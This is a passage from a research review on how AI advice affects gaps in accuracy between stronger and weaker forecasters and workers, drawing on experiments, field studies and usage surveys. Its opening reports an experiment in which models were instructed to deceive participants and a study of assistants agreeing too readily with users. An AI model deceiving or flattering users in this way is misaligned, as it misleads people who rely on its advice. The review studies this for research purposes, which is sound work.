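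Unsure people were also worse at telling good advice from bad. When people were 50 percent sure, advisers persuaded them of false answers about as often as true ones, but when people were 90 percent sure, true answers succeeded 17 percentage points more often. Someone who consults an AI because they know nothing about a subject is therefore less able to notice its mistakes.

People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first, but they were not clearly better at resisting the adviser either. People who scored higher on need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking, resisted somewhat better. Each one-standard-deviation increase on that scale was associated with a drop of about 4 points in the adviser's success rate.

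In the third experiment, some people got a single line naming the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. The single line changed 17 percent of answers, while conversations changed 42 percent. People may therefore give more weight to a chat assistant than to a bare number from an equally good AI forecaster.

These rates probably overstate how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, made the models disagree with participants in every final conversation, and paid participants nothing for accuracy. Most participants were undergraduates at one university. The evidence about feedback is stronger, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third experiment and the result matched those of the first two.

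#### Assistants that agree too much

Real assistants often make the opposite error and agree too readily with users. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 economic decisions with AI help. The model had a measurable tendency to agree with its users, but it still brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together and made them more accurate on questions with an objective answer. The convergence weakened when the researchers made the model more agreeable. An assistant's ordinary tendency to agree therefore seems to reduce levelling but not prevent it.

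### When experts discount good advice

Stronger forecasters can also lose accuracy by following advice too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people generally moved further towards an estimate labelled as an algorithm's than towards the same estimate labelled as other people's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. NSI's summary of a talk by Logg, *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), identifies these professionals as working in national security.

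Discounting of this kind can narrow the gap only because the strong forecaster misses an improvement. In the model's example, the gap is 0.0200 if both forecasters give the AI a weight of 0.5, and 0.0181 if the strong one ignores it.

Newer evidence on experts comes mostly from medicine, and it shows them trusting AI advice both too little and too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. In another study, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. But when researchers showed radiologists wrong mammogram readings that supposedly came from an AI, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. Experience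 reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that people follow AI at the right times. An expert who has learned to distrust older software may ignore a good system, yet accept a plausible error on a hard case.

Weaker experts may still gain more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. It measures calibration by how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their average accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate without AI improved more with it. Part of this could be regression to the mean. The association was weaker before the analysis controlled for calibration, which suggests that low ability raises the gain from AI and poor calibration lowers it, as in Caplin and colleagues' experiment.

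### When others can see

Some people follow AI less because of how doing so looks to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help choose 30 percent of them for a second job at double the pay. Almog told some workers, chosen at random, that the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

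Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance on it was private, and in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when the evaluator could see their reliance. They also spent about 10 percent longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. All of them knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

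Almog attributes this to workers' fear of looking unsure of their own judgment. Each worker could choose a trait for the employer to praise in public feedback. More than twice as many chose confidence in their judgment when the feedback would also reveal their AI use. The fear was justified, because when Almog later asked some of the workers to rate others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's answer slightly more than one mistake, although they could earn more by picking the most accurate person.

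Almog's workers cut their switching by about 14 percent, and the fall was similar across levels of experience on the platform, but an equal fall in reliance can affect weak and strong forecasters differently. In the averaging model, the same cut lowers the weight on the AI from 0.5 to 0.43. The weak forecaster's error rises from 0.028 to 0.033, while the strong forecaster's falls slightly, from 0.0081 to 0.0074, because 0.5 was more weight than the strong forecaster should have given the AI. The remaining gap grows from a quarter of the unaided gap to about a third. An organisation that lets managers see how much analysts rely on AI could therefore lose some of the narrowing it would otherwise get.

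### Person and AI together against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis is the broadest summary of whether people successfully combine their judgment with AI. It covers 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. Margondai and colleagues report these effects in standard deviations.

| Performance of person and AI together, compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
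| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than alone, but usually worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

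The averaging model reproduces this pattern of gains and losses if everyone gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.5, regardless of who is more accurate. The strong forecaster then does better than either the forecaster or the AI alone, while the weak one improves but still does worse than the AI. With a weight of 0.8, the weak forecaster would also have beaten the AI. The losses in the meta-analysis may therefore come from people failing to adjust their weight to the quality of the advice, rather than from involving a person at all.

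The meta-analysis does not establish that AI assistance narrows gaps between people, because it compares tasks where the AI was stronger with tasks where people were stronger, rather than strong and weak people on the same task. The results also varied widely, and about 98 percent of the variation between effects reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any one setting.

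Most of the experiments predate today's language models and used simple systems that sorted cases into categories, so the effects may be larger or smaller with a chat assistant that can explain itself and answer questions. The distinction between a weaker and a stronger AI matters more now, though, because good AI forecasters beat most people. Most users are therefore in the same position as the participants whose AI was better than they were. If the earlier pattern holds, they will, like Ming's participants on average, forecast better than they would alone but worse than if they had copied the AI.

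### Whether people know how accurate they are with AI

To decide how much weight to give AI advice, people need to know how good their own first estimate is. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants changed their answer in 27 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. When the researchers helped participants match their confidence to their accuracy, the participants more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This made their reliance on the AI more appropriate in some respects but not all. Without that help, their final answers were no more accurate than the AI's alone.

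Working with AI can distort people's view of their own accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4.

People misjudge the speed of AI-assisted work in the same way. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the time and effort AI saves on simple tasks, which may lead them to use it more than they need to. The developers could have timed their work, but forecasters usually have no comparable check until their questions resolve.

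In forecasting, the people whom AI helps most may also overestimate their own skill the most. A weak forecaster who adopts most of the AI's answer can get a good Brier score that is almost no evidence of their own skill. If they take credit for it, they will give the next piece of advice too little weight or feel ready to forecast alone. They could check their own skill by writing down an estimate before each consultation and later scoring both that estimate and their final forecast, as the experimenters do.

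## Experiments in other work, compared across skill levels

Economists have tested AI assistants on far more people in ordinary jobs than in forecasting, often comparing workers by skill. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten such studies. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven, including studies of customer support, writing and consulting, and widened it in three, which covered investing, entrepreneurship and debating.

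Most of these studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is out of date. Who gained, and why, is a better guide to what a forecasting aid might do.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for small American businesses. The agents' company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents.

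Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, from about 2.0 to 2.3.

To compare agents by skill, the researchers ranked them on speed, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. The lowest fifth solved 0.5 more problems an hour with the assistant, a gain of 36 percent. The highest fifth solved no more problems an hour than before, and the share they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly.

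Some of this could be regression to the mean, since agents in the lowest fifth may have just had a few bad months. When the researchers plotted the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time, they found that all three rose after the assistant arrived. Luck alone would have made the top third's output fall, so it can't explain the whole result, though it could explain part of the difference between the groups. The comparison by experience is more convincing, because luck doesn't affect how long someone has had a job. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. After two months, agents with the assistant did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

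Agents used 38 percent of the suggestions, and this share was similar at all skill levels. That resembles the simplest case in the averaging model, where everyone gives the AI the same weight and the gap shrinks. The best agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as the others did, although the quality of their work had slipped a little. A strong forecaster who gives too much weight to a less accurate AI would have the same problem.

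The assistant shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems and 11 percent for the rarest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents already knew how to handle common problems. When the assistant had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. A chatbot asked for the probability of an obscure event will usually give one, so its users have to notice for themselves when it has too little data.

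*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how often they solved the problem. It also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Writing and consulting

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the work took 40 percent less time, its quality rose by 18 percent, and the differences between workers shrank. In the working-paper version, which the Innovation Growth Lab summarises, they conclude that ChatGPT mostly replaced people's effort and did little to make their skills more valuable. People spent less time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing, and being good at drafting matters less if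 the AI writes the draft.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After everyone did a task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4, GPT-4 with training in how to use it, or no AI. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, including thinking up ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of the tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and graders rated their answers about 32 percent higher.

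An earlier version of the paper reported that the lower-scoring half of the consultants improved by 43 percent and the upper half by 17 percent. These figures, which other researchers often cite as evidence of levelling, are weaker than they look because they leave out the control group and compare each half's scores with AI to the same people's scores on the first task, without it. A reader of the newsletter One Useful Thing pointed out that the difference between the halves could be regression to the mean.

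The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the gap would have shrunk without AI. Across all the consultants, with and without AI, someone who had scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks. A third of the consultants had no AI. If the first score made no difference to the results of those who had AI, an extra point on the first task would have to be worth about 0.5 points to those without it to produce the average of 0.17. On these figures, about half of the original gap, and possibly more, would have disappeared even if nobody had used AI. The 0.17 is itself imprecise, so the true share could be smaller.

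The spread of scores doesn't show levelling either. The standard deviation of the quality scores was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. The spread was about the same in all three groups relative to the average score. GPT-4 may have reduced differences in consulting skill while creating new differences in skill at using AI, as Ming suggested had happened among forecasters.

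#### A task that misled GPT-4

The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details.

| | Correct recommendations |
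|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% |

If GPT-4 always led people towards the wrong brand, it made them get about one in six answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Among people who received training, the share was nearly three in ten, though the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.08). Training might have made people more willing to rely on GPT-4. In an education experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), training and guidance reduced the differences between users without lowering average performance, so the effect of training probably depends on whether the AI is right.

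Graders who did not know the correct answer also rated the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, and they gave consultants with GPT-4 higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong. This matters for forecasting because people have to judge an AI system's explanation of a probability before they know the outcome. Current models might well solve the brand problem, but they still make mistakes, which are hard to spot when they are well argued.

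### People with more and less education

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* provides stronger and more recent evidence that AI narrows gaps. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from an imaginary boss. They had to read a report containing text, a chart and a table, work out what had gone wrong at a business such as a cafeteria, and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

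The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other course after secondary school with people who had less education. Scores are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| With AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

AI closed three-quarters of the gap, and the remaining 0.139 could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The less educated people with AI did much better than the more educated people without it. Regression to the mean can't explain this, since nobody's education depended on luck in a test. About 13 percent of the people not given the assistant seem to have used AI anyway, so the experiment probably understates how much AI helped. An AI system graded the answers and might have preferred text written by AI, but its grades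 closely matched those that two economics students gave to a tenth of the answers.

People sent the assistant about three messages on average, and 64 percent of those who used it pasted its text whole into their answer. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do this. More educated users gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead.

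Everyone then answered questions about the same business without AI. The more educated scored 0.300 standard deviations higher than the less educated among people who had not had the assistant, and 0.200 higher among those who had. Most of the gap therefore returned once the assistant was gone, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The assistant had given the less educated people much better answers, but it had not made them as able as the more educated to explain the problem themselves.

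### When stronger workers gained more

Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, the assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well gained, and those who had been doing badly lost. Dell’Acqua and colleagues add that the weaker owners tended to do worse when they followed the AI's suggestions.

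The averaging model produces such a loss only if the weak person gets advice much worse than their own judgment, or gives it too much weight. Business advice could easily meet that condition, because a promotion might help a shop with spare stock but hurt one short of cash, and a struggling owner may be worse at telling which case applies.

In Roldán-Monés's study of a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more from an AI tool. In Kim and colleagues' research, more knowledgeable investors likewise gained more from AI summaries of earnings calls.

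Studies of software developers disagree about whether AI assistance helps less or more experienced developers more. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent on average and helped the less experienced more. Daniotti and colleagues analysed data on more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The results could differ because experiments control who gets an assistant, while data on ordinary work also reflect who chooses to use one and for which tasks. The two studies also measured different kinds of work.

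### Why the results differ

Several explanations are possible for why AI narrows performance gaps in some kinds of work and widens them in others. The table compares the main studies.

| Work | Who gained more | What the AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Weaker and newer agents | Replies ready to send |
| Professional writing | Weaker writers | Finished text |
| Launching a shoe | Weaker consultants, but perhaps through luck | Finished answers |
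| Replying to a boss | Less educated people | A finished email |
| Running a business in Kenya | Stronger owners | Advice to carry out |
| Debating | Stronger debaters | Help with arguments |
| Predicting earnings | More knowledgeable investors | A summary to interpret |

#### Simple and complex tasks

A common explanation is that AI helps beginners with simple, well-defined tasks and experts with complex, open-ended ones. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and classified tasks by how much knowledge they require, how unclear the goal is, how far the parts depend on one another and how much context they need. It treated a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of the four. Beginners tended to gain more on simple tasks, and the results on complex tasks were mixed. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks, so Benzell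 and Myers' count of seven against three partly reflects which tasks researchers chose to study.

The explanation fits only some of the cases in the table. The more knowledgeable investors gained more when predicting whether a company's earnings would rise, even though that question has a definite answer. The weaker consultants appeared to gain more on a shoe launch, which has no single right approach, though part of that result was probably luck.

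#### Whether people can use the output as it stands

Across all seven cases, weaker workers gained more when the AI produced something they could hand in or send, and stronger workers gained more when they had to interpret the output, carry it out or argue from it. The averaging model also predicts this pattern, because someone who sends a finished reply replaces their own errors with the AI's, while someone who reads a summary still makes their own errors in using it.

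The Argentine experiment tests this more directly. Among people with the assistant, those who asked for help with most parts of the task scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than those who asked for little and worked quickly. The people who asked for more help scored almost the same whether or not they spent much time on the task, so their own effort hardly mattered once the AI had written the answer. But people chose how much help to ask for, so those who asked for more may also have differed in other ways.

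Seven cases are too few to settle the question, and an explanation chosen after seeing the results will usually fit them. This explanation also doesn't account for whether the output is correct. In the consultants' brand task, people could use GPT-4's recommendation unchanged, and many who did were wrong.

#### Choosing which advice to follow

The weaker Kenyan owners may have gone wrong in deciding which suggestions to act on. Support agents also had to choose, and they ignored 62 percent of the assistant's suggestions, but the weaker agents still gained the most.

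Feedback may explain the difference. A support agent who sends a bad reply soon hears from the customer and can try something else. A shop owner who changes prices or stock may wait months for the result, and may not know whether the change caused it. The support assistant had also learned from people who were good at the same job, while the owners asked about businesses that differed from one another. Having to choose which advice to follow probably hurts weaker users most when a bad choice is harmful and slow to show.

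#### How researchers measured skill

When a study sorts people with a noisy test, regression to the mean can make levelling look larger than it is. This explains part of the consultants' result. It can't explain the studies in which stronger people gained more, because it would make their gains look smaller.

The trait researchers use to sort people also matters, because an AI tool can narrow the gap along one trait and widen it along another. Kim and colleagues sorted investors by financial knowledge, which people need to understand a summary of an earnings call. If they had sorted the same investors by reading speed, the summaries might have narrowed the gap, since slow readers have the most to gain from a shorter text. The Argentine researchers chose education, which is related to many skills, including some the AI could supply, such as writing a clear email.

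### Which kind of work forecasting resembles

Answering a fixed list of forecasting questions is a simple task by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' definition. It requires knowledge and sometimes a lot of context, but the goal is clear and people can usually answer each question separately. Beginners tend to gain more on such tasks.

The form of the aid also matters. An AI forecaster's probability resembles the suggested replies that support agents received, while a research summary resembles the summaries investors received and may help stronger forecasters more. A chat assistant could provide either, depending on whether the person asks for a number or for information.

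Slow feedback makes forecasting less like customer support and more like running a business, so a weak forecaster will have trouble learning to distrust a bad AI system. But a forecaster with a good AI system can limit the damage by using its number every time, whereas a shop owner can't make a profit just by copying an AI system's answer.

Radiology is probably the closest parallel among the professions. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray estimates the chance that the patient has a disease, may see an AI system's estimate, and gives a final judgment. Anyone could adopt the AI's number, so by the reasoning above weaker radiologists should gain more. In the analysis of 227 radiologists, this held among those with similar calibration, but those who gave AI predictions too little weight did not improve on average. A ready-made answer evens out performance only if people use it. Support agents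 and the people answering the boss's email had a strong reason to do so, since it saved them work. Adopting a probability saves much less work for a radiologist or forecaster who has already formed a view.

### What one-task experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, everyone does the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts that AI narrows performance differences within a task but does not think this shows it will reduce economic inequality. Junior and senior workers usually do different tasks. For example, a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner deals with clients, and AI is better at drafting memos. AI may also raise productivity more in well-paid office work than in low-paid service jobs, which would widen the gap between occupations even if it narrowed every gap within them.

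Experiments that give workers an assistant also can't show what happens when a company uses AI instead of hiring people. Lichtinger cites research with Hosseini in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. But if AI lowers the expertise a job requires, more people can compete for it, which could reduce the pay advantage of those already in it.

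Much of this objection concerns pay and employment. For two people answering the same forecasting question, the difference in their accuracy is what matters, and a one-task experiment measures it. The objection matters more for an organisation that employs forecasters. If AI forecasts replace the work of junior analysts, it makes little difference that those analysts would have improved with an assistant.

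#### Why a gap can shrink and then grow

Benzell and Myers point out that most jobs combine several tasks, so even among people with the same job, AI's effect on the gap can reverse as the AI gets better at one of those tasks.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at two tasks. Workers hand a task to the AI only if the AI is better at it than they are. Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 4 at the first task and 9 at the second, and a weak worker has 1 and 4. The AI can do only the first task.

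| AI's skill at the first task | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

At first, only the weak worker benefits, and the gap halves. Once the AI is better than both workers, they both use it, and each further improvement helps the strong worker more because they are better at the second task. An experiment under the conditions in the table's second row would find that AI narrows the gap, while repeating it with a much better AI would find that AI widens it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts a similar narrowing and then widening, but there the gap widens because workers differ in how well they find opportunities.

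The relative gap, however, narrows with AI. The strong worker produces three times as much as the weak worker without AI, and 1.5 times as much at every level of AI in the table. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether AI had widened the gap in the last row, depending on whether they measured it in absolute or relative terms.

The gap can also widen from the start if the stronger worker is worse at the task the AI takes over. Suppose one forecaster scores 9 at weighing evidence and 1 at finding it, while another scores 1 at weighing it and 4 at finding it. If output is the square root of the product of the two scores, their outputs are 3 and 2. A search tool with a score of 4 raises the first forecaster's output to 6 but doesn't help the second, who already searches that well, so the gap grows from 1 to 4.

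The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this assumption doesn't fit the consultants and Kenyan owners who did worse with AI. They recommend that researchers measure workers' skills at each task and compare them with the AI's, which would make it easier to predict the effects of a better AI model. An overall measure of skill, such as the ranking of support agents, can't provide this comparison.

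#### How this applies to forecasting

Output can grow without limit in Benzell and Myers' model, but uncertainty in the world limits how accurate a forecaster can be. As an AI forecaster approaches that limit, two people who follow it closely will too, so the gap in their accuracy on a fixed list of questions can't reopen much. This part of the levelling evidence holds up best against the objection, but it depends on people using the AI's forecast.

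The value of a person's forecasts has no such limit. Someone good at choosing questions could gain more from each improvement in AI, as the strong worker does in the lower rows of the table.

In the model, aids that do the whole job are also better for equality than aids that do part of it. Benzell and Myers find that the shortest path to equality is for AI to improve evenly across tasks. An AI forecaster that finds the evidence, weighs it and produces a probability comes close to this on a fixed question. A research tool that only finds evidence leaves the weighing to the user, so forecasters who weigh evidence better could pull further ahead as the tool improves.

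## Who uses AI aids, which ones, and at what cost

In the Argentine experiment, AI closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, but the researchers had given them the assistant. Normally people decide whether to open a chatbot, which one to use and what to ask it. According to *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, which covers evidence up to February 2026, AI mostly narrows gaps when researchers assign it, but people who choose to use it tend to be those who were already ahead.

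### Who uses AI

In *Who Benefits From AI?*, Bailey (2026) collects figures by income and education from the US Census Bureau and from a poll of American and British workers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 American adults about chatbots in February.

| Measure | Higher-use group | Lower-use group |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past two months, by household income | 77% ($150,000 or more) | 42% (under $25,000) |
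| The same, by education | 75% (bachelor's degree) | 33% (no high school diploma) |
| Use AI daily, by workers' pay | over 60% (high earners) | 16% (lower earners) |
| Ever use chatbots, by age | 63% (under 50) | about 25% (65 and over) |
| Use chatbots daily, by gender | 27% (men) | 20% (women) |

The Census Bureau's June 2025 figures count people as AI users if anyone in their household uses AI, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* Households with several earners tend to have both higher incomes and more people who might use AI, so the figures probably exaggerate the difference in use between rich and poor individuals. Income doesn't seem to be the only factor, though. The Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* reports a regression on 7,209 adults from the same survey, in which use rose strongly with both education and income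 and fell with age.

In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by February 2026 Pew found no difference. Men still used them more often and were more confident in their ability to do so (22 percent against 15 percent). The gap in regular use seems to last longer than the gap in trying AI at all, and regular use probably matters more for learning to question a chatbot well. Income differences may also pass to the next generation. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) is based on a survey of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers.

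Anthropic's data, the best known on differences between countries, show that people in richer countries use its chatbot Claude far more, with little sign of poorer countries catching up. But Claude use is a poor guide to AI use in general. Only 6 percent of American adults use Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, and they are unusually well off.

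Half of American adults never use a chatbot, and price can't be the main reason, since anyone with an internet connection can use one for free. Six in ten non-users in Pew's survey gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third said they didn't know how to use one. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. But people who don't know what a chatbot could do for them may well say they aren't interested. Bailey cites Google research in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among British women.

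Users also differ from non-users in ways unrelated to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers from 18,000 Danish workers to their tax records and found that those who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed. Usage data therefore can't show how much AI helped anyone. In the Census survey, 53 percent of AI users with household incomes above $150,000 said it made them more productive, compared with 30 percent of those with incomes under $25,000. The higher-income users may have used it better or had office jobs where it is more useful.

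### How unequal use changes the gap

The averaging model gives a rough estimate of how much AI still narrows the gap when weaker forecasters use it less. In the earlier example, weighing the AI's advice optimally cuts a weak forecaster's error from 0.090 to 0.018 and a strong forecaster's from 0.010 to 0.007. Suppose weak forecasters use AI as often as the lower-income group and strong ones as often as the higher-income group.

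| Weak forecasters who use AI | Strong forecasters who use AI | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.080 |
| 16% | 60% | 0.070 |
| 42% | 77% | 0.052 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.011 |

With the Census figures, AI removes about a third of the average gap instead of most of it, and with the daily-use figures, about an eighth. Unequal use means AI narrows the gap much less but doesn't widen it, because each weak user gains so much more than each strong one. If 77 percent of strong forecasters used the AI, the gap would widen only if fewer than about 3 percent of weak ones did.

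This assumes that people with higher incomes forecast better, though income and forecasting skill are only loosely related, and that people who use AI for anything also use it for forecasts.

### What people ask about

Far fewer people use chatbots to think about public events than use them at all. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8 percent of American adults had asked a chatbot about that year's elections, mostly about candidates or issues. Haner (2026) found that more Americans get news from chatbots than in 2025, but 57 percent of those who do say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. These surveys covered news and information rather than probabilities, so even fewer people probably use chatbots as forecasting aids.

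People who choose their own questions may choose ones that AI can't help with much. The Kenyan business owners in Otis and colleagues' trial could ask their AI mentor anything, and the stronger owners' revenue rose by more than 15 percent while the weaker ones' fell by about 8 percent. According to *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, the mentor's advice did not differ between the groups, but the weaker owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where the advice was more difficult to act on. Similarly, a weaker forecaster might ask "Will the economy be all right?" when a stronger one would ask whether unemployment will pass 5 percent by June.

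### Which services people use and what they cost

Richer people also tend to use different chatbots. The research group Epoch AI pooled three American surveys from March and April 2026 and found that 80 percent of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 60 percent for ChatGPT, 56 percent for Google's Gemini and 37 percent for Meta AI. Among all adults, the share was 50 percent. People in those households were therefore about four times as likely as other adults to use Claude in a given week, but a little over half as likely to use Meta AI.

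Richer people don't necessarily get better forecasts. In Csaszar and colleagues' venture tournament, Claude models ranked near the bottom among the AIs, and someone who chooses a chatbot for its writing or coding may not get the best forecaster.

Few households pay for AI. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports that the bank PNC found subscriptions in the card data of about 2 percent of American households, up roughly 155 percent in a year. Most paid $20 a month, and the average subscription lasted seven months. Bank of America put the share among its own customers at about 3 percent. The share is several times higher in a survey by the market research firm Parks Associates, *Only 16% of households use a paid version of an AI application*. The survey may have counted subscriptions paid for by employers or AI features bundled with other products,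 which would not appear as AI payments on a household's card. Households earning over $125,000 make up the largest share of those with AI spending, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream*, although median spending grew fastest in February among those earning $75,000 to $125,000.

A paid subscription is only one of several ways to get a forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Price | Time |
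|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market price | Free, if a market exists | Immediate |
| Free chatbot | Free | Minutes |
| Chatbot subscription | Usually $20 a month | Minutes |
| Specialised AI forecaster, low effort | $0.25 to $3 a question | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Specialised AI forecaster, high effort | $2 to $5 a question | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Team of superforecasters | Thousands of dollars | Days to weeks |

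The prices for specialised forecasts come from *Forecast*, the documentation of FutureSearch, which sells them. FutureSearch also gives new users $20 of free credit, enough for four to ten high-effort forecasts, and sells plans at $20 and $99 a month. The estimate for human teams comes from Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Alexander says these teams take weeks, but Good Judgment promises answers within days in *Who are the Superforecasters?* On these figures, a human team costs at least several hundred times as much as a high-effort AI forecast.

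A cost of $5 is a small barrier for anyone in a rich country with one important question, such as whether to accept a job or sell a house. They would have to know that such services exist, though, and give the system the facts it needs. FutureSearch describes a test question about how many subscribers a business would have if it kept its price the same. With no details about the business, the system gave a range from 660 to 22,000. For about the same price, adding two sentences saying how many subscribers it had, and how many joined and left each month, narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. A narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate, but the first answer was about a business the system had made up.

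### Whether a six-month lag matters

Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems that forecasting companies build around them. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, had put the lag at 9 to 12 months in July. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the lag is about nine months, with a range of about 6 to 12. This figure is the lead of the best GPT-5 bots over a plain GPT-5 bot (5 to 11 points a question) divided by the general models' rate of improvement, about 0.9 points a month. The true lead was probably somewhat shorter because the best bots were partly lucky.

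If general models stay six months behind specialised systems, a gap in accuracy remains for as long as the specialised systems keep improving, and its size depends on how much they improve in six months. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 points a year, or 0.008 in six months. In the averaging model, suppose one weak forecaster copies a specialised system with an error variance of 0.010, and another copies a general model with an error variance of 0.018. The difference between them is about a tenth of the difference between either of them and someone of the same ability with no AI, whose error is 0.090. Even if progress is now twice as fast, the lag adds about a fifth as much error as not using AI.

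A strong forecaster could combine the specialised system with their own judgment and reach 0.005. The gap between them and the weak forecaster with the general model would then be 0.013, about a sixth of the original 0.080. Paying for the better system would give the strong forecaster an advantage, but the cheap one would still close most of the original gap.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* supports the same conclusion with a rougher scale, which puts the average person at 0, the best general model at 20, the best specialised system at 30 and professional forecasters at 35. Some of these numbers are guesses. On this scale, asking any leading model provides two-thirds of the gain from using the best specialised system.

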